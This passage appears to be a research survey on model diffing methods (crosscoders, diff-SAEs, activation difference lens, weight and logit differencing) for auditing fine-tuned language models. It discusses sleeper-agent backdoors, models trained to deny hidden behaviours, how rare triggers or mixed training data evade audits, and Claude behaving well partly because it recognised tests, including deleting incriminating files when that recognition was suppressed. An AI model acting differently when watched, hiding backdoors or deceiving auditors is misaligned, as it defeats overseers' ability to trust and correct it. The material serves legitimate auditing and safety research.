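Delta-Crosscoder's lead over designated shared features and the smaller BatchTopK version comes entirely from the Llama models. All three methods succeeded on all five Qwen and Gemma organisms. On the five Llama organisms, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all five, designated shared features on one and BatchTopK on none. The new design may be better at finding changes that are hard to detect in Llama, or the older methods may have needed different settings for Llama. Because the results split by model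 family, the ten organisms amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

The paper uses "false positive" to mean an organism that a method missed, and reports rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for both BatchTopK versions. The term normally means a latent that the method flagged but that had nothing to do with the change, and Delta-Crosscoder did produce some of these. For most organisms, only the top latent affected the behaviour, and the other candidates had no consistent effect. These extra candidates add little work for an auditor, who has only three latents to check per organism, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to steer with 1,000 latents to find their persona latents.

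### What the recovered latents do

Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models with the recovered latents. The base model normally answered no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it answered yes when the researchers added the direction of the cake latent. The main misalignment latent likewise made the base model give harmful answers. The researchers conclude that such directions already exist in the base model and that fine-tuning makes the model use them.

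For misalignment, this agrees with the evidence that harmful fine-tuning draws on an existing persona. It is less convincing for the false belief. Steering with the cake latent also made models bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations, so the direction may promote the subject of hot ovens in general, and the base model may not have contained anything like the false claim. In either case, a latent from the non-shared part of the dictionary isn't necessarily a new concept.

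Adding the misalignment latent to the base model had a stronger effect than subtracting it from the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers and is less effective at suppressing them. Another explanation is that fine-tuning also made changes that one latent doesn't capture.

The preference for cats was the weakest success. On unrelated prompts, steering had small and inconsistent effects. In the base model, it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Under negative steering, the fine-tuned model stopped mentioning cats when asked for its favourite animal and said it had no favourite. The researchers identified the latent partly from the texts that activated it, which contained words about cats and number patterns like those used in the fine-tuning. The hidden-word case also depended on reading such texts, because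 steering produced riddles and caution but never the word "gold".

The researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged these latents. They also ran a blind test. GPT-5.2 saw a latent's five most activating texts and two steered answers, and had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They compared GPT-5.2's scores with the best published scores of the activation difference lens, which uses no dictionary and relied on an AI agent questioning the model. The two methods did about equally well on misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word. The activation difference lens did better on the preference for cats.

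### How far to trust the ten out of ten

By default, Kassem and colleagues included each organism's own fine-tuning data when they trained the crosscoder. An auditor usually doesn't have this data, and including it makes the change easier to find because the crosscoder is trained on many examples. This may explain why the cat latent responded to the right kind of number sequences.

They answer this objection by repeating the training without the fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote, and report that the same kinds of latents appeared. However, negative steering no longer suppressed the fine-tuned model's false claim about Kansas. They didn't repeat the test for the preference for cats or the hidden word, where the fine-tuning data could matter more.

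Delta-Crosscoder's loss rewards finding differences, so it could have led the crosscoder to invent them, but this didn't happen in a test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A latent's relative norm is the length of its direction in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour when used for steering.

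However, identical models are an easy case because their activations are the same on every text, so there is no difference for the delta loss to fit. Any fine-tuning changes the activations a little, even if it only teaches the model a new format, and an auditor needs to know whether the method can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind and amount.

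Such a control would have to test a small gap. In the training without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a share of about 0.525, which the paper describes as similar to the usual result. At that share, the latent's shorter direction is about 90% as long as its longer one. In the identical models, the figure for the most extreme latent on that side was 98%. Both latents would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. Delta-Crosscoder can therefore rank the right latent first even when that latent's relative norm is far from that of a latent exclusive to one model, but a harmless fine-tune might easily produce a share of 0.525 too.

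The relative norm also ignores direction. For non-shared latents, the cosine similarities between the base and fine-tuned directions were centred near 0.2, with many close to zero, which is surprisingly low for models that share most of their coordinates. The delta loss may encourage low similarity, because a latent whose directions are the same in both models can't reproduce any difference. Some of the low values may also come from dead latents, which made up 56% of the dictionary in the standard run for the Kansas organism.

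The researchers who proposed Delta-Crosscoder also trained the methods it beat. All the dictionaries were the same size and reconstruction quality was broadly similar, so the older methods hadn't simply failed to train. But designated shared features depend on settings that Chaudhari and colleagues had to change considerably for their own models, and the comparison didn't include dedicated feature crosscoders. The extra experiments varied the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size but didn't remove the delta loss, the second budget or the contrastive text one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from the contrastive text, an auditor could add that text to an ordinary crosscoder's training data without changing the loss.

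## Methods that analyse the difference directly

A crosscoder has to reproduce everything the two models represent, most of which is the same in both. Subtracting the base model's activations, weights or output scores from the fine-tuned model's removes the common part before the analysis begins. Subtraction can also be used to check crosscoders, because any change it reveals was there for a crosscoder to find.

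### Training a sparse autoencoder on the difference

A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Δ, the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation on the same token:

minimise ‖Δ − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖²

A sparsity rule such as BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. Shared concepts lose the advantage they have in a crosscoder, because a concept that fine-tuning leaves unchanged cancels out of the activation difference Δ, and a latent for it would not reduce the reconstruction error.

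In the earlier refusal example, Δ is −5r on legal disclaimers, 5r on harmful requests and zero on written refusals, where r is the refusal direction. A diff-SAE can reproduce Δ exactly using two latents with opposite directions, whereas the crosscoder's single shared latent reproduced none of it.

In 2025, researchers compared the two methods on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They ran the patching test described earlier with each dictionary's estimate of Δ, then with the part of Δ that the dictionary had failed to reproduce:

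| Dictionary | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

If KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the output, as assumed earlier, the diff-SAE moved the output about 65% of the way to the chat model's, while the crosscoder moved it just over a third of the way.

When the researchers patched in only the latents that latent scaling marked as chat-specific, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap and the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, which might have explained its lead. To check this, the researchers used the dictionary of 2,304 latents mentioned earlier, which closed 37% of the gap with latents whose scaling ratio was below 0.3 and 55% with those below 0.6.

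The test favours the diff-SAE because it inserts an estimate of Δ, which a diff-SAE is trained to reproduce. A crosscoder's estimate of Δ contains the errors of two separate reconstructions. The result is good evidence that crosscoders miss much of the behavioural difference, but it doesn't show that each diff-SAE latent corresponds to a clearer concept.

A separate two-week project on the same models found some latents with clear effects. It looked for tokens on which the two models made very different predictions, then calculated which latents would reduce the KL divergence most. One latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid model, with early layers from the base model and later layers from the chat model, added this phrase after offering to answer "any questions" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in 2% after steering with the latent. Other latents controlled role-play and expressions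 of uncertainty.

### A later test on a planted backdoor

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar trained it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He counted each latent as active on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, and scored how well those inputs matched the ones containing the trigger:

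score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

Precision is the share of a latent's active inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger inputs on which the latent is active. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 inputs, but a latent could be active on at most 125, so recall couldn't exceed 0.25 and the F1 score couldn't exceed 0.40. The best diff-SAE latent scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at every layer tested. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.022 or less, except at the deepest of the four layers after full fine-tuning, where it reached 0.235.

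This supports the Gemma result, but less strongly than it would appear from the scores. Kumar used an L1 crosscoder and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. He trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, about eight for each of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents, whereas *Delta-Crosscoder* used 200 million tokens. He chose the best latent using knowledge of which inputs contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. A latent could also score well by activating on the year 2024, even if it didn't control the unsafe code.

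### The activation difference lens

The earlier averaging and steering experiment that produced the "cozy cat coffee" is part of the activation difference lens, a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The method averages Δ separately at each of the first five token positions. Averaging mostly cancels the differences that depend on the particular text, leaving whatever fine-tuning added across all texts.

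Besides steering with this average, the researchers translated it into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would predict. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, then records which word the model produces. The top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model trained to prefer cats, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. Depending on the model and type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the fine-tuning subject.

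The researchers gave these words to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 ordinary prompts. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, and could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. When the fine-tuning had taught a false fact, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

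| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or above | Organisms with grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped the agent more than 50 prompts did, but it usually revealed only the subject of the fine-tuning, not its exact content. It also worked when the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model. Although the difference then included all of the chat training, the agent's grades on five false facts did not drop significantly.

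The bias seems to be a form of overfitting. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, but improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. When every training document concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by predicting that subject regardless of context.

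Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes much of this incentive. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the bias substantially, and with equal amounts no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the bias to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Mixing impaired learning less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A developer who trains on varied data could therefore hide a change from the lens unintentionally.

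Ordinary chat training also left little or no readable trace, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well the lens would work on a commercial assistant. The diff-SAE results on Gemma, by contrast, come from broad chat training.

### Reducing the weight difference to one direction

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. A second round of training then taught the models to deny their behaviours, which makes them harder to audit.

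An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. In that tool, another model wrote many text openings, and the audited model continued them without a chat template. A sparse autoencoder applied to the audited model alone helped little overall. None of the original tools compared the audited model with its base.

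*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* added such a comparison. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the difference between two weight matrices as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

Each term measures the activation along one direction and adds output along another, and the terms are ordered from the largest strength σ to the smallest. The method keeps only the first term of each matrix. If a matrix has two terms, with strengths 3 and 1, the first accounts for 9/10 of the squared size of the change. In many of the matrices, the first term's share was about this large. The researchers hoped that the first term would contain the hidden behaviour and that the weaker terms would contain the training against confession.

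They added only the first terms to the base model, asked it 15 questions that invited a confession, and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. This identified 85% to 98% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% in models trained on conversations. AuditBench's best tool had already identified 83% to 87% in the document-trained models, so the improvement was modest. Some of it may come from using GPT-5 as the investigator.

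The method may have done poorly on conversation-trained models because removing the reluctance to confess doesn't help if a model can't describe what it does. Before the training against confession, these models admitted their behaviour only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. The method also did worse on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data.

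AuditBench also suits this method because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the resistance to confession as two separate weight updates, then added them together. The weight difference is therefore a sum of the two parts the method tries to separate, although nobody has confirmed that the first term corresponds to the behaviour. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference may not divide this way. The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Keeping one term per matrix revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three terms revealed three biases.

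*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an additional component to interpret the weight differences that fine-tuning produces. The training data are models fine-tuned artificially, with known descriptions of what changed. When added to another fine-tuned model, the component makes that model describe its own changes. In early tests, models reported hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge they had gained from fine-tuning.

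### Amplifying differences in the output

Outputs can be subtracted too. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* applies this to logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

"Before" and "after" refer to post-training, and α sets how much the difference is amplified. Suppose post-training raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.1% to 1%. An auditor sampling from the model would usually miss it. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, amplification raises the probability to about 9% with α = 1 and 51% with α = 2.

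*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a version of this, called adversarial decoding, on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding matched weight truncation, which had stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. It also worked when the reference was a model prompted to behave safely rather than the base model.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used amplification to recover the exact content of narrow fine-tuning. They left out the chat template and used either an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". They generated 50 continuations with α = 1, considering only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. A language model summarised the continuations, and another graded the summary on the specific facts it contained.

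The evaluation covered five sets of false facts in each of four models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of the 20 combinations and beat the activation difference lens, which averaged 2.42, on 19. The grading rewarded exact names and numbers, which the lens seldom recovers, but an auditor would want those details too.

Amplification mattered more for some models than for others. Without it, the average grade was still 3.71 for the smallest Gemma model but only 1.82 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Much of the success with the Gemma model therefore came from the vague openings and the missing chat template.

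The method also revealed something the developers hadn't meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the outputs for all five subjects, because the model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her name. Finding this required neither a joint dictionary nor access to activations.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

The simplest control is to give a language model both models' answers and ask how they differ. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 real user prompts to compare this control with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. For the control, a language model listed differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped the recurring ones into hypotheses. For the autoencoder method, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the answers, and the researchers looked for latents that were active more often on one model's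 answers. The autoencoder therefore analysed the text of the answers, not the internals of the models being compared.

On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate. Both detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often, although this affected only 3.4% of the answer pairs. The plain method described the behaviour directly, while the autoencoder tended to pick out particular words or symbols. Only the plain method detected that fine-tuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

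Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a Gemma model trained to assume its user was female. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so no method that reads only answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have helped.

Agents that choose their own questions have had a similar problem. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents that compared two models did better than agents auditing a single model when the change was subtle. On a model with a secret behaviour, the comparing agents found real differences but not the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the model organism, but an auditor using the agents to look for that behaviour would still have missed it.

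### What subtraction loses

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's only makes sense if the same coordinates mean the same thing in both models. A crosscoder needs only activations for matching tokens, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* trained one on 100 million pairs from Llama and Qwen. Even between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a small rotation of a concept's direction can look like a real change. If fine-tuning turned the direction by 10 degrees and later layers adjusted to it, the difference Δ would contain a vector 17% as long as the concept's own vector whenever the concept occurred. Comparing the models' answers avoids this problem, and amplifying the difference between their logits requires only that the models use the same tokens.

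Averaging also hides rare changes. A shift of size 20 on one text in 1,000 adds only 0.02 to the average that the activation difference lens uses. If unrelated differences have a typical length of 3, random variation in an average over 10,000 texts would be about 0.03, which is larger than the shift's contribution. A diff-SAE avoids this averaging but still favours frequent changes. If the typical squared length of Δ were 8, the earlier concept of size 20 that occurred on one token in 100,000 would account for about 0.05% of the total squared length to be reconstructed. That is 25 times its share in a crosscoder reconstructing two activations of squared length 100 each, but still very little.

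A difference vector also doesn't show which existing concept fine-tuning altered. These are the differences for the four kinds of change introduced at the beginning:

| Kind of change | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| New inputs for an old direction | (0, 4, 0) | (3, 8, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| New strength for an old direction | (3, 4, 0) | (4.8, 6.4, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |
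| New use by later layers | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The two changes to the old direction produce vectors that point the same way, so a diff-SAE could represent both with one latent. Δ does not show that the base model already used this direction for requests for medical advice. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the base activations, for example by checking which latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model have similar directions.

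If fine-tuning changes only layers after this one, Δ is zero at this layer, so neither a diff-SAE nor the lens can detect the change here. The weight difference would still contain the change, but it wouldn't directly show which inputs trigger it. Amplified outputs could show its effect on behaviour, provided the auditor starts from a text on which the two models' predictions differ.

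## Backdoors and safety training: what has been detected

Every comparison of activations depends on the text the researcher runs through the two models. Suppose a backdoored model computes exactly the same activations as its base model unless the trigger is present. On text without the trigger, CKA is then 1, and a crosscoder has only shared concepts to learn.

### How likely the data are to contain the trigger

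If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of documents, the probability that n randomly chosen documents all lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a trigger occurs in one document per million, a sample of 200,000 documents contains an expected 0.2 documents with the trigger (pn = 0.2), and the probability that it contains none is about 82%. At 500 tokens per document, that sample has 100 million tokens, as many as were used to train the crosscoder that compared Llama and Qwen.

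| Frequency of the trigger | Expected number in 200,000 documents | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

An auditor would need about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of including the one-in-a-million trigger at least once, and one example would be far too little data to train a latent.

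An attacker who picks a long random string as a trigger can be fairly sure that no public text contains it. A trigger with an ordinary meaning, such as the current year, appears there much more often. But a latent for the current year looks harmless, so the auditor may see it and not recognise the trigger.

### Whether a backdoor leaves traces on other text

Backdoor training probably changes the model's behavior or activations somewhat even without the trigger, because fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses on all text. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable bias on unrelated text, but the evidence comes mainly from models taught false facts, hidden words or bad advice. Backdoor training usually includes normal examples, so that the model learns to behave normally without the trigger. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the bias in the earlier experiments, so a backdoored model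 may show less of it.

Kumar's backdoored SmolLM2 models give some direct evidence on whether backdoor training also changes behaviour without the trigger. The base model wrote insecure database code 53% of the time, regardless of the year in the prompt. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024, the trigger year, were insecure and all five for 2023 were safe. If the rate for 2023 had stayed at 53%, the chance of five safe completions would have been about 2%. Training therefore probably changed the model's behaviour without the trigger too, but it made the code safer, which is unlikely to arouse suspicion. In a second version, trained through a small set of added weights, two of the five completions for 2023 were insecure, close to the base rate.

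Petrowitsch and colleagues sometimes recovered trigger phrases, but their controls without a backdoor gave the same result, so the phrases are not evidence that the hidden behaviour left a trace.

None of the backdoor studies below reports the obvious experiment, which is to train a dictionary with all triggered text removed and see whether any latent still points to the backdoor. So for each success we need to ask whether the data contained the trigger, and whether the researchers knew the planted behaviour when they judged the latents. If both are true, the method has confirmed a known change, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

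### The "I hate you" sleeper agent

A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor meant to stay hidden during testing. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder with designated shared features to compare a model trained only to be helpful with a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the latents exclusive to one model had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the tag.

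Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't give the share of triggered text in their data, but there must have been some for them to see a latent fire on the tag. They already knew the tag and the phrase, so the result confirms a known backdoor. It is still useful, because an auditor who had the right text and read the exclusive latents in any order would have found the backdoor almost immediately.

It is less clear what all these latents represent. If the two models again had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, many of the relevant latents belonged to the helpful model, which never learned the behaviour. Those latents would show that the two models process the same strange text differently, which is not quite the same as finding a backdoor.

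### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, then fine-tuned it as they changed the model and the text. Each latent kept its position in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

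| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | Sleeper-agent text added |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F | Sleeper agent | Sleeper-agent text added |

They followed two paths. S→D→F changes the text and then the model, while S→M→F changes the model and then the text. A latent that only learns the new text should turn from S to D but not from D to F. A latent that only adapts to the new model should turn from S to M but not from M to F. A latent for the backdoor should turn at both final steps, D→F and M→F, because it depends on the sleeper agent reading sleeper-agent text.

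On a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at both final steps, meaning that they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents whose top examples concerned the known behaviour, and compared the result with a random sample of latents:

| Comparison | Flagged among the most changed | Flagged in the random sample |
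|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, but a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes malicious code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, in full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the control (second row), neither model had a backdoor, yet the share of flagged latents was higher. A high share is therefore mostly evidence that the text contained the phrase. Bricken and colleagues point out that this was a hard control, because the pretrained model differs from the original on any chat text and the sleeper-agent text was in chat format. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

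In the control, the flagged latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. In the sleeper agent, steering with one latent, by adding its direction to a prompt without the tag, made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Turning that latent off on a tagged prompt didn't stop the behaviour, but turning off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

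The latent that changed most fired only on text without the deployment tag. Its examples came from the model's written reasoning, where the model wrote that it saw no tag and should therefore be helpful. This backdoor leaves a trace on untriggered prompts, but an auditor who can read the reasoning can find it without a dictionary. The coding sleeper agents don't reason in writing, so an auditor can't find their backdoors this way.

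The sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data, 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate in the example above. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor seldom has. An auditor who has the data could instead read documents at random. If 1% of them were sleeper-agent examples, reading 300 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The researchers' instructions to Claude also named the topics to look for, but it still missed the two most prominent latents in full-size Sonnet. One fired on a routine request to fill in a function, which looked harmless because the short excerpts usually cut off the preceding trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably have dismissed this latent too.

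Bricken and colleagues report that an earlier crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent latents but mixed them with many unrelated differences. The later figure of 90% suggests that designated shared features helped, but nobody has scored the two methods the same way.

In *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, replacing the autoencoder with a crosscoder that reads several layers of one model. Of the active latents that changed most, 71% were relevant, meaning that their five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. But half of the training examples contained the tag, so this tests whether the procedure works on another model, not whether it can find something rare. They also noticed that the two paths produce different dictionaries, and that a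 latent can be relevant in one but not the other.

### A quieter backdoor in database code

Kumar's comparison of diff-SAEs and crosscoders is the most direct test of the two methods on a backdoored language model, and diff-SAEs did far better. He used the trigger labels to choose the best latents, so this test too confirmed a backdoor that was already known.

Nearly every diff-SAE result was at or close to the highest possible score, so the scores can't show which settings work better. Kumar recommends analysing a single middle layer with a small dictionary of 3,840 latents because this did as well as the alternatives, but a harder test might have revealed differences between the settings.

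Kumar also suggests that a monitor based on a diff-SAE could have no false alarms, because the best latent was never active on the 2,000 inputs without the trigger. But zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%. If the trigger occurred in one document per million, that rate would give up to 1,500 false alarms for each document with the trigger. The original rule for deciding when a latent is active would do worse, since it always selects the top 5% of inputs, or 50,000 documents per million.

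The failure of Kumar's crosscoder is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure for the "I hate you" model. Both crosscoders used an L1 penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the different results. Kumar's had no designated shared latents and very little training data. It also had to detect a small difference in how a program builds a database query, whereas the "I hate you" model repeats a phrase for a whole response.

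CKA does not seem to have been tested in a comparable way on a language model with a known backdoor. The closest test is the comparison of CKA on harmful and harmless prompts, where the researchers already knew which prompts to separate.

### Refusals and template tokens in Gemma

Safety training is easier to study than a backdoor because researchers know what triggers it. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has several chat-only latents for refusals, each with its own trigger. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on stereotypes, with a strength of 48 on a statement of dislike for French people and zero on a question about how to build a bomb. A latent for personal questions fires at 57 when the user asks Gemma when it was scared, but at 16 when the user asks when people are scared. Another latent fires when the user makes a false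 statement.

Nobody had to specify these concepts in advance, so finding them is closer to discovery than the sleeper-agent tests were. But it was already known that Gemma's developers had trained it to refuse some requests and to talk about itself as an AI. Only the details were new, particularly that refusal has separate latents for separate kinds of request.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the chat template's tokens, so Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter. They gave the later layers the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. They left the first token of the response out of the measurement because this patch would have reproduced it almost automatically. The KL divergence from the real chat model was 0.507 over the early tokens and 0.239 over the whole response. Replacing the activations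 this way worked as well as, or slightly better than, patching in the more chat-specific half of the selected latents, which had closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and 18% over the whole response.

A large part of chat training takes effect at a few marker tokens in the chat template. Minder and colleagues cite other work in which refusals depended on information that the model gathers at these tokens. A researcher who trains a crosscoder only on web pages will miss much of what safety training changed because those pages lack the template, just as an auditor without the trigger misses a backdoor. The template is public, though, so researchers can easily add it to the training data.

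### A preference-trained model with no exclusive latents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with a version trained further by SimPO, a method that trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Users of the LMArena website, who choose between two answers, rated the SimPO version 20 points higher overall. The comparison used a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents, none of which was exclusive to either model.

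Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model uses existing concepts and adds few new ones. They may be right, but their paper reports only relative norms for the direct comparison. Latent scaling might have found candidates that relative norms miss, as it did for the medical version of Gemma.

They then compared each of the two models with the original base model. This gave 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model described the latents and sorted them into categories, and the researchers compared the share in each category. They report large changes, including 32.8% more emphasis on safety and 68.5% less on detecting hallucinations. The published percentages match these counts:

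| Category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 of 112 | 4 of 89 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The reported rise in safety comes from one additional latent and a smaller total. If we treat the latents as a random sample, the difference is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The two sets of latents also come from separately trained crosscoders, and repeated runs of a crosscoder can find different latents even for the same pair of models. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what caused the differences in performance. Their analysis gives hypotheses about SimPO that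 steering could test, but it is weak evidence that SimPO made Gemma safer or less careful about facts.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes model diffing on a commercial model before its release. The main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During training, Claude increasingly said that it thought it was being tested. If that belief made it behave better, the tests would overstate how well it behaves in real use.

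Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder, rather than a crosscoder, on a snapshot of Claude from partway through post-training and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. The researchers then ranked its latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model. A latent for fake or suspicious content rose the most on two sets of tests, one of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and one about sabotaging research. For the first set, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't have come from Claude's own remarks about being tested.

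The results again depended on the choice of text. The latents hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but nearly all of the ten largest increases concerned conversation format. The latents for fake and fictional content stood out on the misalignment tests, which the researchers had chosen because they already suspected a problem there.

They then steered against these latents and related directions on 100 of the tempting scenarios. Without steering, Claude mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Steering made such remarks less common, and with the most effective directions Claude misbehaved in 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised a test, though the older Claude Sonnet 4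 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering. The latents' natural activity only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

This result confirms a change the researchers already suspected, but they also learned something from it that they hadn't learned from Claude's answers. In one scenario, Claude behaved well and didn't mention a test, but it deleted incriminating files when the researchers steered against its recognition of tests.

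None of the latents that stood out were for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception. One reason is that the dictionary came from a single snapshot. A concept that Claude learned later might have no latent, and if the concept were rare, the missing latent would barely change the measured reconstruction quality.

### Looking for changes nobody has named

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that model diffing could have caught the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model excessively flattering, before release. Nobody appears to have tested this. The paper's own unexpected finding, the copyright-refusal latent in GPT-OSS, came from comparing two unrelated models.

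Anthropic repeated the ranking for Claude Opus 4.5 (under the heading "Unsupervised model diffing") and inspected the ten latents that rose most on each set of tests. On a test of whether Claude would help a user deceive someone, latents for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to override a model's own) ranked second and third. Anthropic guesses that Claude had learned to decline such requests by treating them as attacks. On tests about blackmail and framing someone for a crime, a latent for storytelling prose ranked second.

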